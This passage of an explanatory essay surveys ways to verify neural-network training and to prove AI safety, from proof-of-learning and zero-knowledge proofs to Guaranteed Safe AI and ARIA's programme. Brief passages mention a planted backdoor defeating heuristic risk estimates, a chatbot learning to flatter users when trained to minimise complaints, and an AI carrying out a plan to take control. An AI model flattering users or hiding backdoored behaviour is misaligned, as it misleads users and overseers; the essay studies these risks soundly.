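Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, developed the first approach. The trainer saves the parameters every k steps and records the settings, which examples were in each batch, and a hash of those examples. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data. Changing the data even slightly gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs that share one. The checker then works as follows:

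1. Test whether the starting parameters look random, or ask for a record of how they came about. Otherwise a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim a lucky start.
2. In each pass through the data, find the largest changes between saved checkpoints.
3. Repeat the k steps behind each of those changes and compare the result with the saved parameters.

One test used ResNet-20, an image classifier with about 270,000 parameters, trained for 78,000 steps. Saving one checkpoint for each of the 200 passes over the training data takes about 216 MB in total.

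The checker can't require the repeated training to produce exactly the same parameters. Jia and colleagues repeated a whole ResNet-20 run with the same starting parameters and batches. The distance between the new and original final parameters was 95.5% of the distance between the original parameters and those of a separately trained network. When they repeated single steps from saved checkpoints, the figure was 0.1%. The checker therefore repeats short stretches of training and accepts any difference below a set tolerance.

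Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record would take at least as much work as training. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), a group that included several of the same researchers, showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that it can take much less. Forgers can exploit the tolerance and can also control which steps the checker repeats. If the checker examines only the largest changes, for example, smaller invented ones go undetected. The group concluded that a provably secure version would require a better understanding of optimisation, including how hardware noise affects training.

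*Training Witnesses* chooses the steps at random instead. The trainer's own computer replays about 1% of them during training and adds the results to a chain of records, each of which depends on the one before. If the choices are independent, the probability that s fraudulent steps all go undetected is 0.99ˢ, which is 99% for one step, 37% for 100 and 0.7% for 500. The records also contain a fingerprint of the parameters before and after every step, so the trainer can't swap in different parameters between steps without detection.

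The developers tested this on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, and it lengthened training by at most 19% for the largest. But the guarantee assumes that the trainer cannot tamper with the program that selects and records the checks, even though it runs on the trainer's computer. To prevent tampering, the practical version relies on scrambled code, which is a weaker basis for trust than standard cryptography.

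### Why the same run gives different results

Rounding makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions. Chips with different numbers of cores or amounts of memory split the same sum differently. Even on a single chip, the result can vary from run to run, because parallel threads may finish in a different order. Each difference is tiny, but it affects every later step.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by fixing the order of addition. Each entry in a matrix product is a sum, and its RepOps library computes different entries in parallel but always adds the terms within an entry in the same order. Chips that follow the same arithmetic standard then produce results that match to the last bit. With RepOps, training a Llama model with 1 billion parameters took 67% longer on an A100 chip and 374% longer on a T4, which has less memory. RepOps supports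 only 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU.

Arun and colleagues also describe a rounding rule by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, under which chips calculate in 64-bit arithmetic and then round to 32 bits. In decimals, for example, if two chips get 0.73418 and 0.73421, both round to 0.73 and the difference disappears. But if they get 0.73499 and 0.73501, one rounds down and the other up. In such close cases, the trainer records which way it rounded, and the checker rounds the same way. For GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, these records took up 18 MB per step, and training GPT-2 took 20–40% longer. The rule fails if the chips' results differ by more than the extra digits can absorb.

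Making runs repeatable on one fixed set of chips can add much less overhead. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports an overhead of 1.6–8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100 chips. However, there is still no low-overhead way to do this for one common method of splitting larger models across chips.

### Settling a dispute with one calculation

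Verde uses RepOps to settle disputes. A client pays two trainers to run the same program, and each returns a hash of the final model. If the hashes match, the client accepts the result. If they differ, a referee, who may be the client, looks for the first step at which the trainers disagree.

Suppose the run has a million steps. Both trainers send hashes of 100 evenly spaced checkpoints, and the hashes match up to the 37th. The trainers then repeat the next 10,000 steps and send 100 more hashes, which narrows the dispute to 100 steps. One more round narrows it to a single step. By then, each trainer has repeated about 1% of the run. They then send hashes for every operation in that step. The referee finds the first operation on which they differ and, if they agree on its inputs, recomputes it to see whose output is right.

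This is why the trainers' arithmetic has to match exactly. A difference in the last digit would change the whole hash, and the referee would rule against an honest trainer.

The client gets the correct result if at least one trainer is honest. If both cheat in the same way, no dispute arises. Both trainers have to do the whole computation, and the referee needs access to the starting model and the training data. The largest test of RepOps was fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which took 126% longer than usual. Saving 100 checkpoints of that model's parameters would require about 3.2 TB of storage.

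### Proofs that keep the data secret

A trainer can produce a zero-knowledge proof of training without revealing the data or involving a second trainer. The trainer first publishes commitments to the data and the model, which fix their contents as hashes do but also let the trainer prove statements about the contents while keeping them secret. The proof then shows that the stated program, run on the committed data, produces the committed model.

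Much of the work is proving that large sums are correct, often with the sumcheck protocol. For example, the trainer might claim that f(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy adds up to 11 over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1.

1. The trainer adds f(x, 0) and f(x, 1) and sends the result, 2 + 7x. The checker confirms that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 2 and 9, add up to 11.
2. The checker picks a random x, say 5, where 2 + 7x is 37. The trainer sends f(5, y) = 11 + 15y. Its values at y = 0 and y = 1, which are 11 and 26, add up to 37.
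3. The checker picks a random y, say 4, where 11 + 15y is 71, and confirms that f(5, 4) is 71.

A trainer who claimed that the sum was 12 would have to send a false line in the first round. Two different lines cross at most once, so the false line almost certainly has the wrong value at the checker's random x. The trainer then has to defend another false claim in the next round, and the last check exposes it. Real systems pick x from so many numbers that a false claim has a negligible chance of passing. A sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds, but the trainer still has to process every term.

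The trainer's commitments let the checker confirm the last value without seeing the data. A hash function can replace the checker's random choices, so anyone can check the finished proof later. For functions that are hard to express with addition and multiplication, the trainer proves that each input-output pair appears in a published table.

In *zkDL*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023) proved one update of a network with 10 million parameters in less than a second. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) introduced Kaizen, which needs 15 minutes per step for an image classifier of about the same size. At that rate, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take about 104 days. However, Kaizen combines the proofs of all steps into one, which is 1.63 MB and takes 130 milliseconds to check, regardless of the length of the run.

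Proofs for larger models cover only fine-tuning. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved steps of a method that trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists the latest figures for this system, now called VeriLoRA. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step takes 122–249 seconds on one GPU, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. The paper also lists VFT, which takes 17–31 seconds per step on two to four GPUs, but gives no model size for it.

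Another system in the survey, VeriDP, proves that private training clipped the gradients and added the noise. It takes up to 8.5 seconds per example on one processor core, so a single pass through 50,000 examples could take almost five days.

Xia and colleagues write that proofs of training require so many computing resources partly because training often uses 16-bit numbers, while many proofs use 256-bit ones. The proof also has to account for every intermediate result. For one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model, the proof software allocates about 2.9 TB of memory in total, though not all at once.

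These proofs also use exact arithmetic, so they cover a version of training that uses whole numbers instead of floating-point ones. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that this is not the calculation the GPUs performed. They propose that the trainer publish hashes of intermediate results during normal training, and that an auditor later demand proofs about randomly chosen steps, including their actual rounding. Independent devices would record traffic between the computers, because a trainer could otherwise invent consistent hashes for a run that never happened. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate an overhead of about 2–10% for a model with 405 billion parameters, but nobody has built the system, and they expect a prototype to take about three years. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026) studies interactive proofs for approximate calculations.

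| Method | Who does the extra work | What the checker has to trust | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | The checker repeats some steps | That forgery is expensive, which is false | ResNet-50 |
| *Training Witnesses* | The trainer replays about 1% of steps | That the trainer can't alter the checking program | 2 billion parameters |
| Verde | A second trainer repeats the run | That one trainer is honest | 8 billion (fine-tuning) |
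| Cryptographic proof | The trainer constructs the proof | Cryptographic assumptions and the proof software | 13 billion (fine-tuning) |

### A faithful run can produce a bad model

All these methods check only whether the trainer followed the stated program. If the program has a wrong backward rule or a step size that makes training diverge, a run that follows it still passes.

The trainer may also choose the random seed, which determines the starting parameters and the batches. Suppose one seed in 100 gives a spam filter that lets a particular scam through. A dishonest trainer who tries 500 seeds has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one such seed, and can then prove truthfully that the program produced that filter. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives a method for proving that the final model is close to the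 best one, however the trainer found it. The method requires a convex loss, which large networks do not have. With a convex loss, bounding the distance from the best model can be simple. For example, the loss (2w − 6)² has a second derivative of 8 everywhere, so a gradient of 0.8 means that w is exactly 0.1 from its best value.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also checks the finished model rather than the training run. The trainer commits to a language model, an auditor then chooses some text, and the trainer proves the model's loss on that text without revealing the weights. Since the commitment comes first, the trainer can't adjust the model to suit the test. For 512 tokens of text, proving the main operations took 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Proving time doesn't depend on how long training took. But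 the loss alone doesn't show whether a better model was available.

### Checking that a model is nearly the best in its class

*Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) gives the example of someone who buys a model and finds it is 80% accurate. The task may be so noisy that no model could do better, or the seller may have done a poor job.

Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, defined a way to tell the difference, called PAC verification. The buyer has some labelled data and can question the seller, who may lie. For a fixed class of models, the protocol has to meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

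- If the seller is honest, the buyer accepts a model whose error is within ε of the lowest in the class.
- Whatever a dishonest seller does, the buyer does not accept a model that is worse than this.

The blood test from the section on decision stumps shows how a seller can provide such evidence. A model calls patients sick if their protein level is at most t, but now suppose no threshold is perfect. The seller offers t = 4, which has an error of 20%, and points out two groups that each make up 20% of patients: healthy people with levels between 4 and 5, and sick people with levels between 5 and 6. Any threshold of 5 or more mislabels the whole first group, and any threshold of 5 or less mislabels the whole second, so no threshold has an error below 20%.

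The buyer only has to estimate the model's error and the sizes of the two groups. By the formula for the coin learner, 1,280 labelled patients are enough to estimate all three to within 5 percentage points with 99% probability. For some data, though, this evidence shows only that the model's error is at most about twice the best possible.

The buyer saves little data when there is one threshold but can save a lot when there are many. Suppose each of d hospitals needs its own threshold. Learning them all takes a number of examples roughly proportional to d. If the seller sends a list of the group sizes at every hospital, the buyer only has to check it. Checking d claimed percentages takes roughly √d samples, because the buyer can use how often samples fall in the same group, and such repeats appear long before every group has been sampled. Among 23 people, for example, two probably share a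 birthday, although most days of the year have not come up. For 10,000 hospitals, √d is 100, though the actual number of samples also depends on the required accuracy.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that verification needs far less data than learning for one such class. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) shows that, in general, PAC verification is closely related to such list-checking.

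The buyer can also use data that is easier to obtain. For Boolean functions that combine a few simple patterns, Goldwasser and colleagues gave a protocol in which the seller needs labels for specially chosen inputs, but the buyer needs only random examples. They also found a class for which verification takes about as much data as learning. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) gives protocols for further classes of Boolean functions.

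These classes are much simpler than large neural networks. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists scaling PAC verification to the training of large models as an open problem. Even an honest seller of a large network would usually have no evidence that its parameters perform nearly as well as any others could.

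## Why the training of large networks resists proof, and whether that can change

Nobody has proved that the usual way of training a large network returns a good model. Finding the best network can be intractable, real training violates the assumptions of the convergence theorems, the networks are enormous, and nobody has a formal specification for behaviour such as honesty. Of these obstacles, only the intractability is a theorem, and it probably matters least in practice. The lack of a specification may be the hardest to overcome.

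### Finding the best network can be intractable

If a single cut separates two classes, the perceptron finds it. With two cuts, the problem becomes much harder. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest studied a network with two hidden neurons, each making one cut, that outputs +1 only if the input is on the positive side of both. They proved that deciding whether any weights classify a given training set correctly is NP-complete. A fast algorithm for this problem would also give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems that have no known fast algorithm.

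Their proof disguises one of those other problems as training data. Suppose a school wants to divide its pupils into two classes so that every club has members in both. Give each pupil a coordinate and construct these examples:

- the point with 0 in every coordinate, labelled +1;
- for each pupil, the point with 1 in that pupil's coordinate and 0 elsewhere, labelled −1;
- for each club, the point with 1 for every member and 0 elsewhere, labelled +1.

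Each pupil's point must be on the negative side of at least one cut, so the cuts divide the pupils into two classes. Suppose all the members of a club were on the negative side of the same cut, where the weighted sum is below some threshold θ. The all-zero point is on the positive side, so θ is at most zero. Every member's weight is then below θ and negative, so the sum of their weights is also below θ. That puts the club's point on the negative side, which contradicts its label. Any network that fits the data therefore gives a solution to the school's problem, and any such solution gives two suitable cuts.

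Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021), in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, proved the stronger result that training two-layer networks is as hard as deciding whether a given system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Most researchers believe that this is harder than NP-complete problems. One difficulty is that the solution may involve irrational numbers such as √2, so nobody can write out all the digits for others to check.

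That proof used networks with specially chosen connections. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) extended it to ordinary two-layer ReLU networks with two inputs and two outputs. According to *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), the problem might be undecidable for some other activation functions, which means that no program could always answer it.

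These theorems don't rule out a proof that training works on realistic data, because they imply only that no fast method works on every dataset, assuming P ≠ NP. They also depend on the network being barely large enough to fit the data. In the school example, a network with one hidden neuron per training example could fit the data easily, because each neuron could recognise one example. Many image classifiers have more parameters than training images. Bertschinger and colleagues add that practitioners usually design their networks to make training easier. A user also needs only a good model rather than the best one.

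Some problems seem hard even on random data. Suppose the label records whether a hidden subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones, and some labels are wrong. Nobody knows an efficient way to learn this, even if every input bit is a fair coin toss, and some cryptography relies on its difficulty. A proof that training succeeds therefore has to assume something about the data that excludes such cases. Nobody has a mathematical description of photographs or text that is both realistic and precise enough to use in such a proof.

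### A problem that set theory does not settle

In 2019 Shai Ben-David, Pavel Hrubeš and colleagues found a learning problem that cannot be proved solvable or unsolvable from the standard axioms of mathematics. The learner sees random draws from an unknown distribution over finitely many numbers and must return a finite set that will contain most future draws.

If the draws are whole numbers, the learner can return every number from 0 up to the highest it has seen. The argument for decision stumps shows that 93 draws are enough to cover at least 95% of future draws with 99% probability. This doesn't work for real numbers between 0 and 1, because infinitely many of them lie below any draw. Ben-David and colleagues proved that a learner for this case exists if the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the size of infinite sets, is true. But the standard axioms are also consistent with no such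 learner existing.

The result has almost no practical consequences. Its definition of a learner includes any mathematical function, even one that no program can compute. A computer can represent only finitely many numbers between 0 and 1, so a real program could return all of them.

### Training at the edge of stability

The theorems about gradient descent assume a step size small enough for the curvature of the loss. For a bowl-shaped loss with curvature a, a step of size η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηa. If a is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last.

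In 2021 Jeremy Cohen, Simran Kaur and colleagues measured the highest curvature of the loss while they trained networks with gradient descent on all the data. It usually rose to about 2/η, where η is the step size, and stayed near there. The loss fluctuated from step to step but fell over longer periods. They called this the edge of stability. Choosing a smaller step size often does not restore the theorem's assumption, because 2/η is then larger and the curvature rises to meet it.

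A model with two parameters can show why such training does not have to diverge. Suppose it predicts uv, the correct answer is 1, and the loss is ½(uv − 1)². Any u and v whose product is 1 give zero loss, and the highest curvature at such a point is u² + v². With a step size of 0.2, the limit is 10. If training starts at u = 3.5 and v = 0.4, the curvature at the nearby minima is about 12, so gradient descent cannot settle there. The error uv − 1 changes as follows:

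0.40, −0.58, 0.83, −1.18, 1.52, −1.90, 1.78, −1.47, 0.68, −0.31, 0.11, −0.04.

The first five steps increase the loss, but then training converges. Each step multiplies u² − v² by 1 − η²(uv − 1)², so large errors bring the sizes of u and v closer together. This moves the run towards minima with lower curvature. It ends near u = 2.59 and v = 0.39, where the curvature is 6.9.

In 2022 Alex Damian, Eshaan Nichani and Jason Lee described a similar mechanism for general losses, showing that, under certain assumptions, growing oscillations push training back towards lower curvature. In 2024 Cohen, Damian and colleagues derived an equation for the path that training follows once the oscillations are averaged out. The equation closely matched their measurements on several kinds of network, but its derivation was partly informal. Theorists can now predict some training that violates the old assumptions,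 but they have not proved that such training converges for networks in general.

### Proofs for very wide networks

Researchers have proved that training succeeds if a network is wide enough. When the output is the sum of m neurons' contributions divided by √m, each weight has to move by only about 1/√m to change the output by a fixed amount. In a very wide network, each neuron therefore barely changes, and the output is almost a linear function of the parameters. The squared loss is then close to a quadratic, and gradient descent can bring it to zero. The neural tangent kernel, which Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced in 2018, describes this limit.

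The first such proofs required impractically wide networks. Simon Du, Xiyu Zhai and colleagues (2018) proved convergence for two-layer ReLU networks whose width grows with the sixth power of the number of training examples. MNIST has 60,000 training images, and the sixth power of 60,000 is about 5 × 10²⁸. Later proofs need far fewer neurons, but they still usually assume that each neuron barely changes during training.

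Real networks learn features during training, such as detectors for edges or words, which requires their neurons to change. In 2019 Sanjeev Arora, Simon Du and colleagues tested the infinitely wide version of an image classifier on CIFAR-10. It reached 77% accuracy, about 6 percentage points below the corresponding finite network.

Dividing the sum by m instead of √m makes each weight move by an amount that does not shrink as the network grows, so the neurons can learn features. Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach (2018) proved that if training converges for an infinitely wide two-layer network of this kind, it reaches the lowest possible loss, provided the starting weights are varied enough. The theorem does not establish that training converges or how wide a finite network has to be. Greg Yang and Edward Hu extended this kind of scaling to deep networks in 2020. Developers have since used the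 resulting rules to choose step sizes for large networks by experimenting on small ones, a useful method that comes without a guarantee.

### Billions of parameters

The theorems about backpropagation and private training apply to networks of any size because they don't depend on the values of particular parameters. A proof about a specific training run has to account for those values, and training VaultGemma involved 100 trillion updates to individual parameters. Interval methods can compute a range for each value after every update, but the ranges often become too wide to be useful.

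The random choices in a run also depend on each other. Suppose the data consist of two batches with gradients of 1 and −1, and the program shuffles them before each pass. The first gradient is unbiased, since it averages zero, but it determines the second. The standard theorem about SGD does not cover this dependence. Researchers have proved separate theorems for shuffled data, but each such detail of a real training program needs its own analysis.

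Size is also a problem for proofs about finished models. In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of tiny transformers trained to find the largest of a few numbers. Checking every possible input gives the exact accuracy, but the number of inputs grows exponentially with their length. Shorter proofs relied on an understanding of how the network worked and tended to give weaker bounds. Small errors with no simple explanation were a major difficulty, because the researchers had to assume that these errors added up in the worst possible way.

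The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies AI safety, has proposed using heuristic arguments instead of proofs. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set out the idea in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). Suppose a model fails only when ten conditions hold at once, and each holds for 10% of inputs. If nothing is known about how the conditions are related, a proof can only establish that the model fails on at most 10% of inputs. A heuristic argument treats the conditions as independent until someone finds a connection between them, so it estimates the failure rate at one in 10 billion. If two of the conditions are then found to always occur together, the estimate rises to one in a billion.

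Such an estimate can be far more informative than a sound bound, but it can also be badly wrong. If nobody notices that all ten conditions always occur together, the estimate will not reflect the true failure rate of 10%. A planted backdoor could create such a connection. Christiano and colleagues had no general method for turning arguments into estimates and presented finding one as an open problem.

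In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested several ways of estimating the probability of rare outputs from transformers with up to four layers. All of them did better than drawing inputs at random and counting how often the output appeared. The best methods searched for inputs that made the rare output more likely. The methods closest to heuristic arguments extrapolated from the network's internal values and were less accurate.

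### Nobody has defined "harmless"

A property that nobody can state cannot be proved, even with unlimited computing power. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on facts about the world. Advice to start running every day could help one person and kill another who has a heart condition. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but that requires a reliable way to find out what it believes. Honesty raises the same problem, because a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

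Developers can replace harm with something easier to measure, such as the number of complaints. But a chatbot trained to minimise complaints might learn to flatter its users. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Another option is to learn the specification from people's choices, but as Dalrymple and colleagues note, even infinite data often fit several different sets of preferences. Suppose someone always chooses tea over coffee, and having no drink is worth 0. These choices fit values of 2 for tea and 1 for coffee, but also 100 and 1. With the first pair, the person would give up a certain coffee only for a chance of tea above 50%, while with the second, any chance above 1% would be enough.

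No theorem rules out an adequate definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most approaches to AI safety need some formal specification of what a system should do. Ordinary training and testing can proceed with an imperfect specification, but a proof guarantees only what the specification requires.

### The dispute over provable safety

In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that proofs are the only dependable way to control AI systems much more capable than people, because no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. They proposed starting with simple verified parts, such as chips and sensors that reveal any tampering, and combining them into larger systems, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot produce certain pathogens.

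Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, describe a broader family of methods called Guaranteed Safe AI. Each has three parts:

- a world model, which predicts the effects of the AI's actions;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification in that model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

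They compare this with the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Once engineers had better theory, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade.

Verification does not depend on how the AI was trained, so the approach avoids the obstacles to proving that training works. The main example in *Provably Safe AI*, a talk by Tegmark, replaces the network with code. A program examined a network that had learned to add numbers and wrote Python code that did the same thing. The researchers then translated the code into Dafny, a language for verified programs, and proved that it adds any two numbers correctly. Tegmark called this a toy example. He also argued that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as untested drugs are.

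Sceptics reply that the world models are far too weak. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting its effects on a human body. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another talk, says this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a bacterium with an unusually small set of genes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

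Software raises a similar difficulty. A program could send an ordinary request that triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database, so a proof that the program harms nothing would have to cover every system it might contact. Even a complete proof about a DNA synthesiser would cover only its design, so somebody would still have to confirm that the machine in the laboratory matches that design and that nobody has altered it.

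Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a model can include its own uncertainty. If a proof covers n steps and the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, the real system meets the specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this is 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000, so guarantees over many steps need extremely accurate models. The model can also include a range of possible human behavior, with the system required to be safe in every case. This may be too strict for a chatbot, because some possible user could do harm with almost any useful answer.

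The best reply from Dalrymple and colleagues is that an AI that could reliably carry out a complicated plan to take control would need accurate predictions of the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But people may not be able to read and check a model inside a neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that there may be a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability when a model has to predict human behaviour. They also argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but they could still be false.

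The two sides disagree less about narrow guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues say some tasks need no complex specification, such as making computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials. *Formal Verification is Overrated* broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for research on AI safety.

### What the British programme has done so far

The largest test of these ideas is a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Dalrymple launched in 2024. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work, such as balancing an electricity grid, under mathematical safety guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions.

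The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. Developing specialised AI for the programme therefore seemed less useful, because general models would soon have many of the same abilities. ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for that work to tools for modelling and proof, and cancelled the second phase of its projects on physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

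In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan from May 2026, Nora Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, now prioritizes cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure.

An earlier American programme, HACMS, provides a precedent for this narrower goal. It built verified software components that withstood sustained attacks by security experts, including on a helicopter that can carry a crew. ARIA's results so far are more preliminary. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. The 2026 plan still lists working systems with quantitative guarantees as a goal for the programme, which ends in late 2027. ARIA's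 programme has therefore not yet shown whether its original approach could work for a general-purpose AI.

### Proofs are becoming much cheaper

In November 2025, Zhang judged that AI could not have completed the Lean proof about Q-learning with little or no human help, partly because AI models could not reliably translate theorems into formal statements. Zhang also pointed out that Gauss, an AI agent that had recently formalised a major theorem about prime numbers, relied on an 83-page plan written by people. Within a year, *ProofLoom* was automatically translating and proving theorems about stochastic optimisation. In September 2026, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, Anthropic announced that Claude had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own.

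AI now also finds proofs that people could not. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, with a version in Lean. Leslie Valiant, who also introduced PAC learning, had posed the problem in 1979. It concerns the permanent of a matrix, which has the same terms as the determinant but with only plus signs. The theorem implies that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the matrix. Three independently written checkers accepted Anthropic's proof, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

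Verifying practical software is also becoming faster. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* describes a four-week project in which AI agents proved security properties of parts of the Signal messaging app's protocol and found no new flaws in those parts. When the researchers ran the system on older versions with known flaws, it identified the flaws and showed that the proof could not succeed.

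Making proofs easier to produce does not remove worst-case hardness. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in response to the November results that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far away. Such a proof would make the worst-case hardness of training certain rather than likely.

AI agents could help much more with the convergence theorems. They could search for assumptions that real training satisfies, including at the edge of stability, and prove what follows from them. They can also write proofs that are too long for people to write, which would help with large networks. The formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem involved 13 million lines. But a longer proof cannot tighten a bound that is loose because the method discards information, and some facts about a network may have no proof of practical length.

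The specification problem remains, because nobody has stated what makes a chatbot honest or harmless as precisely as mathematicians had stated VP ≠ VNP 47 years before anyone could prove it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could propose specifications, criticise them and find cases where two candidates disagree, but people would still have to decide which candidate is right in each case. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over proving, and part of ARIA's programme is developing ways for people to check them.
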